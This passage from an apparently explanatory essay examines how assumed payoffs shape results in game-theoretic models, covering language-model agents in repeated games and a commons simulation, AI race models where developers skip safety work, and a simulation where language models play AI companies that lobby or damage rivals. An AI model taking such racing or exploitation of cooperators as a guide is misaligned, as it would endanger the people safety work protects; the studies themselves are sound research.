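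Damping might work the opposite way, with agents exploiting an opponent that never retaliates but cooperating with one that would. GPT-5.2's results seem at first to fit this. In the May paper, Ye and colleagues report that against the program that always cooperates, agents with the table earned 2 points more per round than agents with the prose. The payoffs allow no larger difference, since exploiting a cooperator earns 5 and cooperating with one earns 3. The agents with the table must therefore have defected in practically every round.

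That includes the first round. Between copies, agents with the same table cooperated in about 97% of all rounds, so most must have cooperated in the first. The partner's behaviour can't explain a difference that existed before the partner had moved, so something else about the two set-ups must have differed. It may have been the prompt. In the tests of how to present the history, the programs appear as the "opponent" and a copy as the "other agent". If so, some of the damping is another effect of wording rather than of interaction.

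The rescaling study gives another reason for caution about reciprocity. In a repeated game, cooperation benefits an agent only if the partner responds to it, so agents who act on the payoffs should take the partner's moves into account. Han and colleagues found that the choices of all five models depended more on their own previous move than on their partner's. A partner's cooperation raised the chance of cooperating next by 14 to 24 percentage points in four models and lowered it by about 10 in Qwen. The agent's own cooperation in the previous round was associated with an increase of 28 to 75 points.

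### A shared stock that nobody shared

In the examples so far, the program kept score using the payoffs given in the prompt. But a prompt can also describe payoffs that the program doesn't implement. *Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) reports a pilot experiment with 540 agents, meant to test whether language models behave differently when their payoffs have lasting consequences. The researchers discovered that their simulation didn't implement the payoffs described in the prompt.

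The pilot used a task adapted from GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024 to study whether language-model agents can sustain a common resource. Groups of four agents drew on a stock of materials for eight periods. The stock started at 200 units and could not exceed 300. In each period, each agent could request 0 to 36 units, and the stock then partly recovered. The agents were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick or Amazon Nova Pro.

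A third of the agents were told what happened to the materials, but withdrawing them had no further consequence. Another third read the same scenario without that explanation. The remaining 180 agents each started with a reserve of 50 units. Withdrawals went into the reserve, an operating cost of 20 came out of it every period, and an agent was eliminated if its reserve reached zero.

An agent that withdraws w units in each period ends with

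50 + 8w − 8 × 20 = 8w − 110

so its reserve runs out exactly at the end if w is 110/8, or 13.75. To survive, it has to average slightly more than that. The average alone isn't sufficient, because an agent that withdraws nothing for three periods is insolvent before it can catch up.

Agents should have survived easily, because each could request up to 36 units per period and needed only 20 to keep its reserve steady. But 13 of the 60 Claude agents, 15 of the 60 Llama agents and 19 of the 60 Nova agents became insolvent. Depending on the model, the insolvent agents had withdrawn an average of 11.7 to 13.4 units per period, and the survivors 16.0 to 17.7.

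The agents' restraint helped nobody, because one agent's withdrawals could not affect another's outcome. The program granted every request in full, even if the group asked for more than the stock contained, and the size of the stock did not affect any agent's payoff. The four agents had separate reserves, so the program did not implement the social dilemma that the prompt described.

### Why the stock ended at 30

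The stock couldn't collapse either. After each period, the program subtracted the group's requests from the stock and set it to zero if the result was negative. It then added 20% of the gap between the stock and its capacity of 300 units if the group had requested less than half of the available stock, and 10% otherwise. The program checked whether the stock was empty only after this step, when even a stock that had fallen to zero would have recovered to 30 units.

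If all four agents request 15 units every period, the stock falls from 200 to about 49 over six periods. In the seventh, the group requests 60, which empties the stock, and the program restores it to 30. In the eighth, the group requests 60 again and receives all 60, and the stock is again at 30. The stock will stay at 30 for any group that keeps requesting more than 30 units in total each period.

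All of Claude's groups with reserves ended at exactly 30. Downes and colleagues found that simple programs that always request the maximum also end at 30, after two periods, so this figure alone doesn't show that the groups coordinated on a sustainable level. With reserves, Llama's and Nova's groups withdrew less and finished higher, averaging 57 and 39 respectively, but the extra units were of no use to anyone.

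### No free riders

After the game, each surviving agent stated how much it would withdraw if the others withdrew 0, 4, 8 and so on up to 36 units on average. Economists use this method to sort people into types. A free rider in this task is an agent that withdraws the maximum whatever the others do. Downes and colleagues found none among the 493 agents that completed the exercise (the other 47 were insolvent by then). Urs Fischbacher and colleagues classified about 30% of the people in their experiment as free riders, although they used a different game.

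Nearly all the language-model agents answered that they would withdraw less as others withdrew more. Only Nova's agents with reserves varied more, and about half of them still answered this way. When others withdrew little, Llama's agents would take 30 units or more without reserves but about 18 with them, which is not far above what they needed to survive. Reserves made a similar difference for Nova's agents and none for Claude's.

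Downes and colleagues attribute these results to how language models learn. A model trained to predict text has been trained on many descriptions of cooperation but has never had anything at stake in it, so it plays the part that the scenario suggests. The insolvencies fit this account because the agents acted out a story about protecting a common stock and neglected the only real constraint.

The absence of free riders is much weaker evidence that the agents ignore payoffs. As Downes and colleagues say, nobody can free-ride in a simulation where no agent depends on another. The agents also had little information besides the description. An agent that reads about a shared stock has a reason to hold back, even if the code makes holding back pointless, so its restraint doesn't show that it ignores payoffs.

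The insolvencies are harder to excuse, because the program displayed the reserve every period, but they may reflect poor planning more than adherence to a script. An agent that withdraws 13.4 units every period, the average among Claude's insolvent agents, still has 3.8 units after the seventh period and falls 2.8 units short of surviving. Nova's agents with reserves raised their withdrawals as the game went on, as the constraint required, but many did so too late.

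If this account is right, better reasoning should also move models towards whatever the stated payoffs reward, whether cooperation or defection. Downes and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which reasoning models became free riders in public goods games, where players earn more by keeping their contributions. Kundu and colleagues' results also fit this prediction, since their models defected without a similarity score and cooperated once their own calculations favoured it.

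The reserve introduced new arithmetic, a balance that carries over, feedback on that balance and the threat of removal all at once. Downes and colleagues accept that they can't tell which of these changed the agents' answers. They propose a control group with the same reserve and display but no consequences for insolvency. If those agents also settled just above the survival threshold, the numbers in the prompt would be enough to explain the behaviour without lasting consequences.

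They also propose giving the agents varied backgrounds and preferences. All the agents in a condition received the same prompt, so their answers may be similar only because each group consisted of copies of one model. Above all, the program would have to limit requests to what the stock contains and let an empty stock stay empty. An agent that took 36 units would then leave less for the other three, and free riding would at least be possible.

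## How far do models of an AI race depend on the prizes and risks they assume?

Modellers use AI race models to study whether companies or countries competing to develop AI will skip safety work to finish first. Safety work slows a developer down, and finishing first is worth a lot, so all of them may skip it even if they would be better off if none did. A model's outcome depends on how much the winner gets, how much is left for the others, and who suffers from an accident. Nobody has measured these payoffs, so modellers have to choose them.

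### What losing is worth

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 after a disaster. The parameter e is the teams' enmity. If e is 0, they don't care which team succeeds, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

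Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all of them choose the same s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(e × n)

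If μ is at least e × n, every team chooses full safety. With μ at 1, the probability of disaster, 1 − s, is:

| Teams | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 0% |

The same technology can therefore lead to a reckless race or a perfectly safe one, depending on the payoff that represents how much rivals dislike each other's success.

The paper's most surprising result, that teams take more risks when they know more about capabilities, depends less on enmity. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it is safest at every level of enmity they allow for teams to know nobody's capability, not even their own. However, enmity can determine whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's. With two teams, μ at 1.5 and enmity at 1, their formulas give a 50% risk of disaster if capabilities are private and 52% if they are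 public. When enmity is 0.5, the figures are 33% and 30%, so public knowledge is safer.

### Short races and long ones

In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues model two companies racing through W rounds of development. Each round, the companies divide a market worth b according to their speed, and the first to finish wins a prize B. A safe company moves at speed 1 and pays c per round for precautions. An unsafe company pays nothing and moves at a higher speed s, but with probability p it has a disaster and loses everything it earned. Companies choose between the two strategies by copying more successful companies, using the Fermi rule, instead of calculating which is best.

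In a short race for a large prize, b and c hardly matter, and B cancels out. Two unsafe companies share the same prize as two safe ones but reach it s times as fast. The model counts average earnings per round, so two safe companies earn more than two unsafe ones only if

p > 1 − 1/s

Imitation favours safety only at higher risks, because an unsafe company that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. If a company is equally likely to meet either type, safety does better when

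p > 1 − 1/(3s)

With s at 1.5, these boundaries are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, companies rush and earn more by doing so, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation would do harm. Between 33% and 78%, companies rush although they would earn more if all of them were careful. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and recommend regulation there. Above 78%, companies are careful without regulation. With five companies instead of two, the upper boundary rises to 94%.

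Han and colleagues found the same zones when they varied the strength of imitation, which under the Fermi rule is equivalent to rescaling the payoffs. But the boundaries do depend on two less visible choices. One is that a safe company gets none of the prize even if its unsafe rival has a disaster. The other is the use of average earnings per round, which makes an early finish valuable in itself. Changing either one moves the boundaries, again with s at 1.5:

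| Payoff rule | Two safe companies earn more above | Imitation favours safety above |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% | 78% |
| A safe company finishes and collects the prize after its rival's disaster | 33% | 54% |
| Total earnings instead of earnings per round | 0% | 67% |

Under the last rule, there is no zone where rushing is better for the companies, so the warning against regulating a short race no longer applies. Earnings per round make sense if a company can start another race as soon as it finishes one, but total earnings seem to fit a single race to supremacy better. Both rules measure social welfare by what the companies earn. Counting harm to anyone else would lower the first boundary further.

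In a very long race the prize hardly matters, and the conclusion depends on b and c. If nobody catches unsafe companies, two of them earn more than two safe ones as long as p is below 2c/b. However, companies that start out safe and then copy their rival's last move can outcompete unsafe ones once p exceeds c/b. Between c/b and 2c/b, companies are more careful than is good for their earnings, and Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking. With their values, b = 4 and c = 1, this range runs from 25% to 50%. It is that wide only because safety uses up half of a safe company's revenue. If precautions cost 0.2 instead of 1, the range runs from 5% to 10%.

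### A race between two people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of this race. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Each participant represented a company and played against one other. In every round both chose between safe and unsafe development at the same time, then saw what the other had done. The payoffs follow from b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5:

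| Your choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe | Your progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 | 1 step |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 | 1.5 steps |

In every round, unsafe development gives a player a higher payoff than safe development, whatever the rival does. Two unsafe players also get higher payoffs than two safe ones, so the rounds themselves are not a prisoner's dilemma. Any dilemma must come from what happens when the race ends.

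The race lasts at least five rounds. It ends with probability 0.2 after the fifth and after every later round, so its expected length is 5 + (1/0.2 − 1) = 9 rounds. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players get 50 each. The winner, or both players after a tie, may then suffer a setback and lose everything they earned in the race. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which they chose unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version they played. A player who finishes behind gets no prize and faces no risk of a setback.

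For players who make the same choice throughout, the expected totals are:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, unsafe development is the better choice whether the rival is safe or unsafe, and two unsafe players do better than two safe ones. At 60% and 90%, the best choice is to match the rival, as in a stag hunt. The race is a prisoner's dilemma only when the maximum risk is between 13.2% and 51.5%, so none of these three versions is one. Above 92.1%, safe development is the better choice against either kind of rival.

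Players who can change course have other options. Against a rival who is always safe, one unsafe move is enough to win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, this strategy carries a 10% risk and earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for staying safe. Against a rival who is always unsafe, one safe move leaves a player half a step behind but free of all risk. At the same maximum risk, this earns 16.6 points, compared with 6.8 for being unsafe in every round. The first strategy works because a half-step lead wins the whole prize, and the second because the loser faces no risk. If a losing player faced the same kind of risk, the second strategy would earn only about 3.3 points.

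Fernández Domingos and Han built an imitation model that includes such conditional strategies. With strong imitation, it predicts unsafe choices 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development 64%, 56% and 56% of the time at those three risks. The researchers had planned in advance to compare the 60% and 90% risks, and found no difference. Participants' willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict their choices.

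The researchers added the 10% version after seeing how people behaved in the other two. Unsafe choices were somewhat more common in it, but the difference was not statistically significant once they controlled for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups also differed in nationality, as 67 of the 97 participants in the 10% version were South African, compared with 24 of the 105 in the 60% version.

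The imitation model fits these results best when payoffs have little influence. At the best-fitting setting, a company has only a 62% chance of copying another that is 50 points ahead, compared with 50% if payoffs had no influence. Under the Fermi rule, moving from strong imitation to this setting has the same effect as dividing every payoff by 200. A good fit at this setting is therefore weak evidence that the payoffs explain what people did.

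The rival's last move was a better predictor of unsafe choices. A player's odds of making one were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. The effect in the paper's title has less support. Being ahead was associated with fewer unsafe choices only when both players had just been safe, and this was statistically significant in one of the two most detailed analyses. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these analyses were exploratory and that the competition was the same in every version. Since nobody played for a smaller prize, the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe behaviour the prize caused.

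### The same race between language models

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave language models the same race with the same payoffs. Each model played against a copy of itself. For five of them, the approximate percentage of unsafe choices at each maximum risk was:

| Player | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, from round two | 64 | 56 | 56 |
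| GPT-5 nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84 | 71 | 63 |

The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, while GPT-5 nano was careful at every level. Claude Opus 5, one of two Claude models in the comparison, was nearly always unsafe at 10% risk and nearly always safe at 90%. It averaged 33% unsafe choices over the first five rounds, which suggests that it was mostly safe at 60% too. If so, it came closest of the seven models to the choices that earn two identical players the most.

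People varied much more than copies of any one model. Pham and colleagues sorted 760 individual records into eleven groups by the similarity of their moves in the first five rounds. People appeared in all eleven groups, while every record from Claude Opus 5 fell into two. Similar averages can hide differences in how people and models choose. GPT-5.4 nano's overall rate of 54% was close to the human 56%, but its choices depended little on the rival's last move, which was the best predictor of people's choices.

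The same payoffs therefore led to very different behaviour, and as in other games, the prompt's wording had a large effect. A sentence about the company executive's appetite for risk could change a model's share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Pham and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, could follow the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round changed the standings only 22% of the time. It was not one of the seven models compared with people, so this test doesn't show how well those models could follow the race.

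In races with three to five companies, the payoff for safety also falls as companies are added. Pham and colleagues kept the market at 4 points and deducted 1 point for safety, whatever the number of companies, N. If all of them are safe, each earns 4/N − 1 points per round, which is 1 point with two companies, 0 with four, and a loss of 0.2 with five. If larger groups made more unsafe choices, the reason could therefore be the lower payoff for safety rather than the number of rivals. Pham and colleagues recognise that group size and payoffs change together. Neither of the two models they tested became steadily less safe as the group grew from three to five.

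### Four companies and one score

Another 2026 simulation, a proof of concept, is much closer to the real industry. Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek play the companies that developed them. Each turn represents a year, in which a company can take up to two actions, such as buying computing capacity, investing money, lobbying its government or damaging a rival's influence. Companies can also message each other. Panels of three language models check the proposed actions and grade each company's behaviour for alignment.

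A company's overall score is a weighted combination of this alignment grade and a formula. The developers found that the weights heavily influenced the outcome. Companies bought computing capacity and invested when the formula counted for more, but sent more honest messages and held back in the race for computing power when the alignment grade counted for more. Someone who ran the simulation with only one set of weights could therefore report that AI companies race, or that they show restraint, when the choice of weights had built in that result. The developers consider it most realistic to adjust the weights to the scenario, but then whoever writes the scenario makes the most influential payoff choice.

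Such a simulation can still be useful for comparisons in which the weights stay fixed. The developers report that companies cooperated more when they exchanged more messages. They could check whether this result depends on the weights by running the simulation with and without messages under several sets of weights. If messages made a similar difference each time, the weights would be unlikely to explain the result. So far the developers have completed only dozens of three-year runs, without a statistical analysis, and the simulated companies never lie about their actions.

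They could also vary the weights to find out when models stop holding back and start racing. A model that held back even when the alignment grade had no weight would be showing restraint that the score did not reward. DeepSeek would be a good candidate for this test because it repeatedly became more transparent than its assigned values suggested, and the developers suspect that the simulation's design may encourage this. Test runs can also reveal faults in the simulation. Some earlier models on the panels made arithmetic mistakes when enforcing resource limits, and newer models fixed the problem.

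### Must the winner take everything?

Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, complain that models of AI development concentrate on arms races and winner-takes-all prizes. They point out that open and proprietary models can coexist and serve different customers. Companies can also share safety tests or agree to distribute exceptional profits, as the Windfall Clause proposes. The criticism comes from inside the field, since Han also helped write the 2019 race model and both of the 2026 race studies.

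Giving the runner-up a share of the prize shows how much this matters. Suppose that a company which finishes second in the 2019 model receives a fraction q of the prize and the winner gets the rest. In a short race, imitation then favours safety if

p > 1 − (0.5 + q)/(s × (1.5 − q))

With s at 1.5 and nothing for the runner-up, this gives the original boundary of 78%. If the runner-up gets a quarter of the prize, the boundary falls to 60%. If it gets half, the boundary falls to 33%. Two safe companies earn more than two unsafe ones above that same level, so the dilemma zone disappears.

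Some models do make the value of losing adjustable. Enmity did this in 2013, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) has a similar parameter for the size of the winner's advantage in a race between two countries. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the order of the payoffs, arguing that the risks of racing make it a bad choice even for a self-interested country. It also cautions against relying much on the numbers in its tables beyond their order. That is reasonable for an argument about which game countries are playing, but a model needs more than the order of the payoffs to locate a boundary such as 33% or 78%.

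Changing the prize can also change which policies help. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the companies race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Giving each company more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but its effect on the risk of catastrophe once that AI arrives reverses at this market size.

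Some incentives to race, however, do not come from the prize. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the contest between developers from two other causes of racing, which are impatience and each developer bearing only part of the danger it creates. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies may race at full speed even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI.

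Defenders of simple race models say the models are meant to explore possible outcomes, not to forecast. Han and colleagues argued in 2019 that there were not yet enough data on AI development, but that a model could at least show which outcomes are possible under which conditions. Pham and colleagues similarly say that an idealised race is valuable for the control it gives the modeller. This defence works well for conditional claims. But Han and colleagues also call their 2019 model "directly useful for policy makers", and their advice on when to regulate requires knowing the probability of disaster, the speed gained by skipping precautions and the right payoff rule. Pfleiderer calls a model a "chameleon" if it is used to give real-world advice while its assumptions are defended as idealisations, and this model would be one if its payoffs were defended that way.

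Comparisons within the model require less information. In a short race, giving the runner-up a larger share of the prize, up to half, narrows the dilemma zone for any value of s, whether companies count total earnings or earnings per round. In this model, that is a reason to look at profit-sharing even if nobody knows how likely a disaster is.

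## Can measured preferences replace chosen payoffs?

If nobody can defend a model's payoffs, the obvious remedy is to estimate them from what people do. Bruch and Mare tried something like this when they replaced Schelling's threshold with preferences from a survey of Detroit residents. Laboratory games seem even better suited to this kind of estimation, because the experimenter sets the money payoffs and records every choice. But the utility function is still unknown, including how much the players care about one another's earnings.

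### Public goods games with real players

Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, had groups of 24 people play a public goods game over the web, in a network where each player had five neighbours. In each of ten rounds, players received 10 points and chose how many to contribute. The program multiplied each contribution and split it equally among the contributor and the five neighbours, so players faced the same dilemma as in the pot game.

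Wunder, Suri and Watts (2013), in *Empirical Agent Based Models of Cooperation in Public Goods Games*, used data from over 150 players and almost a hundred games to build simulated agents. They compared several rules for predicting a player's next contribution. One of them has three parameters:

next contribution = w₁ × own last contribution + w₂ × D × neighbours' average last contribution

Here w₁ and w₂ are weights, and D = (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), where n is the number of rounds left, counting the current one. D shrinks towards 1 as the game nears its end, so neighbours matter less and contributions fall. When each agent's parameters were fitted to one real player, the simulated average contributions were hard to tell from the real ones by eye. This was also true in games where computer players always contributed everything or nothing.

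The same rule did badly when Wunder and colleagues compared individual contributions instead of the average. Most people contributed either 0 or 10 points, and they tended to jump from one to the other. The rule makes generous agents cut their contributions gradually, so the simulated players drifted into the middle of the range, where few real players were.

Suppose that a player has just contributed 10 points, the neighbours averaged 5, the weights are 0.5 and 0.4, and D is 1. The rule predicts a contribution of 7. But if 70% of such players contribute 10 again and 30% drop to 0, the average is also 7, although nobody contributes 7. Wunder and colleagues therefore built a random version of the rule, which usually repeats the last contribution or drops to zero, with probabilities that give the same average. They measured the mismatch with the real distribution by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,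 which is zero for a perfect match:

| Rule | Mismatch, averaged over four kinds of game |
|---|---|
| Three-parameter rule | 1.83 |
| Random version of the same rule | 0.48 |
| Random rule that ignores the neighbours | 0.59 |
| Learning from payoffs | 1.12 |

The last rule is the only one in the table that uses payoffs. Its agents become more likely to choose contributions that have earned them more, or would have. The rule did worse than one that ignores both payoffs and neighbours. This doesn't show that people ignored their payoffs, since the version tested had no parameter for caring about other players' earnings.

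The best-performing rule therefore describes players' behaviour but not their preferences. Wunder and colleagues used it to simulate networks of up to 2,400 players, and found that neither the size of the network nor the average number of neighbours affected contributions. The finding about neighbours is doubtful because, in the original game, a player with 11 neighbours would get back half as much of each contributed point as one with five, and the fitted rule doesn't account for this. Wunder and colleagues acknowledge that "we cannot say" how players would behave if the return on a contribution changed with the number of neighbours. A rule fitted under one set of payoffs is of little help in predicting behaviour under others.

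### Language models in place of students

In June 2026, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, compared language models with people in a repeated game on networks. The people were 1,229 final-year high-school students from 42 schools in the Spanish region of Aragón, according to *Gender Differences in Cooperation*. One network was a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each on average, and the other had 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours. Against each neighbour, a player earned:

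| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 7 | 0 |
| **You defect** | 10 | 0 |

P equals S, as in Nowak and May's game. The prompt called the two actions green and brown, told the agents to maximise their own earnings, and said that their neighbours were human.

Nine open-weight models cooperated at very different rates on the grid with identical payoffs and instructions. Llama 4 came closest to the human average, so the researchers used it for the main comparison. Its cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as the students' had. Its cooperation rate was about the same on both networks. The table shows the average cooperation rate and, in brackets, the standard deviation between individuals, both in percent. In the reshuffled versions, players got new neighbours every round.

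| Network | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 36.8 (17.0) | 29.1 (6.9) |
| Uneven network | 40.5 (15.8) | 31.4 (14.8) |
| Grid, reshuffled | 29.2 (20.9) | 23.8 (4.7) |
| Uneven network, reshuffled | 32.2 (20.9) | 36.1 (8.9) |

Even the averages differ by 4 to 9 points, although the researchers had picked the best of nine models. The differences are much larger at the individual level. On the grid, the students varied more than twice as much as the copies of Llama 4. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also calculated what would happen if everyone cooperated at random, with the same probability, set to the average human rate. On the fixed uneven network, these random players matched the distribution of students more closely than Llama 4 did, although they had the advantage of starting from the correct average.

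The agents also responded to their neighbours differently from the students. After an agent on the grid had cooperated, its probability of cooperating again differed from the students' by an average of 39 percentage points across different numbers of cooperating neighbours. After an agent had defected, cooperating neighbours had the opposite effect on it from their effect on students. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random ones reduced the 39-point difference to 25 but did not correct the reversed effect. A similar rise and fall in total cooperation can therefore come from quite different decisions, and someone who fitted payoffs to the total alone could not detect the difference.

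### Many payoffs, one pattern of behaviour

Even a perfect fit leaves the payoffs open. Suppose a modeller observes a large, well-mixed population in which one third of people cooperate, and correctly assumes that they are playing a snowdrift game and following the replicator equation. By the formula for the mixed equilibrium, a share of one third shows only that T − R is twice S − P, which is true of all three matrices below. Now suppose that a government starts paying people 0.5 for every cooperative act:

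| T, R, P, S | Cooperators now | Cooperators with the payment |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 2 | One third | One half |
| 4, 3, 1, 1.5 | One third | Two thirds |
| 3.5, 3, 1, 1.25 | One third | All |

The modeller can't say which of these will happen. As an earlier example showed, the modeller also can't tell from the share of cooperators whether mutual cooperation has a higher payoff than mutual defection.

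Inverse reinforcement learning means working backwards from an agent's behaviour to its reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied the single-agent case and found that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. They suggested choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This produces a single answer, but it depends on the modeller's choice of criterion, so part of the payoff choice remains. More data of the same kind may not help either. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that several rewards can fit equally well even with infinite data.

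Games add further ambiguity. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* that a matrix of zeros is consistent with any equilibrium, because nobody can gain by changing their action. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024) give the example of two hunters who always hunt the stag together in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If this is an equilibrium of a single round, R must be at least as large as T, but S and P can be anything. With T = 0, R = 2, P = −1 and S = 0, cooperating is better whatever the other hunter does. With T = 2, R = 2, P = −10 and S = −1, one hunter can defect without lowering their own payoff, and the other does best to keep cooperating for a payoff of −1.

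Even the conclusion about R and T fails if the hunters expect to meet again. As in the pot game, players who care enough about the future can then sustain cooperation by threatening to stop cooperating for good after one defection. Permanent cooperation is therefore consistent with both a prisoner's dilemma and a game with no temptation to defect.

All these examples assume that people choose well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption and show that any reward function can then fit any behaviour, given a suitable account of how the person plans. For example, someone who perfectly maximises a reward acts the same as someone who perfectly minimises its opposite. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are very simple. The modeller therefore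 has to assume something about the update rule to infer payoffs from behaviour.

In *Can we replicate real human behaviour using artificial neural networks?*, Jäger and Reisinger (2021) gave agents hand-picked levels of self-interest, altruism, conformity and fairness. The agents reproduced, at least qualitatively, the main types of player that Fischbacher and colleagues had found in their public goods experiment. Conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do, appeared both when agents were highly altruistic and when they were set to prefer payoffs close to everyone else's. The good match with the experiment therefore doesn't show which of these motives real people have.

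### What measurement narrows down

Measurement can still rule out many payoffs. The best-studied case is Fehr and Schmidt's model of envy and guilt, which Hughes and colleagues built into their agents' rewards. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates from 40 articles. The average weight on envy (α) was 0.467, with a 95% interval from 0.302 to 0.642, and the average weight on guilt (β) was 0.331, with an interval from 0.266 to 0.396. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α at 5 and β at 0.05, which is more than ten times the average envy and less than a sixth of the average guilt. Applying those results to people would require rerunning the games with values much closer to the measured ones.

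The measured range also shows where more runs would be useful. In Axelrod's matrix, exploiting a cooperator is worth T(1 − β) to a player who feels guilt, compared with 3 for cooperating. Across the whole interval for β, cooperating is better if T is 4 and exploiting is better if T is 5, though only just at the upper end. For T between about 4.1 and 5, the better choice depends on which β is right, so a modeller should test several.

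However, giving every agent the average β would repeat the mistake of fitting only totals. Fehr and Schmidt originally assumed that 30% of people have a β of 0, 30% have 0.25 and 40% have 0.6, which averages 0.315. If every agent had that average, they would all exploit cooperators at T = 5, whereas in the mixed population the 40% with a β of 0.6 would rather cooperate with a cooperator.

The estimates also depend on how researchers obtain them. Nunnari and Pozzi found more envy and less guilt in games where players respond to one another than in tasks where one person decides alone. In *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) had the same people play four games. The players' measured aversion to inequality helped to predict the group's behaviour but predicted individuals' behaviour less well, and the motives a person showed in one game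 were only weakly correlated with those in another. A value of β from a sharing task is therefore a reasonable starting point for a model of public goods, but researchers still need to test other values.

Researchers can narrow the range further by changing the situation and observing the response. In the snowdrift example, testing the payment of 0.5 on a small population would show which of the three matrices was right. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove a related result for a single agent whose choices contain a known kind of randomness. Observing the agent pursue the same reward with two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity about that reward.

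Barbara and colleagues suggest estimating the whole set of payoffs that fit the data and choosing among them later. A modeller could then run the simulation across that set. But even the set can be hard to estimate. In an exact equilibrium, if a player always picks option B, then B must pay at least as much as A. If the player picks A once in a thousand rounds, the two must pay exactly the same. Someone who watched 100 rounds would have about a 90% chance of never seeing A, in which case they could not tell which situation they were watching. Barbara and colleagues show that the problem is manageable if one allows players to be slightly wrong, or assumes that they use every action in their repertoire reasonably often.

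### Situations that have not happened yet

Payoffs for actions that nobody takes are the hardest to measure. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) shows that parts of the payoffs can remain undetermined if players don't try enough of the available actions. In a situation that has never occurred, there are no actions to observe.

The race to build advanced AI is such a case. People who compete for a £2 prize in an experiment reveal something about how they take risks for £2, but very little about what a company or government would gain by finishing first. A modeller who borrows preferences measured elsewhere has to assume that they carry over, and Blanco and colleagues found that they carry over poorly even between small games played by the same people. Company accounts could supply some of the numbers in a race model, such as the cost of safety precautions, but not the value of winning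 or the losses from a disaster, because nobody has yet finished such a race.

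## Which checks show whether the payoffs carry the result?

Even when nobody can measure the payoffs in a model, several checks can help show how much a result depends on them. Each check misses something, so a result that passes one may fail another.

### Solving a simplified version by hand

The easiest check is to calculate what the payoffs alone would lead to, without running a simulation. The modeller removes the mechanism used to explain the result and simplifies the rest of the model until it has an exact solution. Usually that means analysing a single round between two players or a large, well-mixed population. If the payoffs alone already lead to the main result, the mechanism probably wasn't needed.

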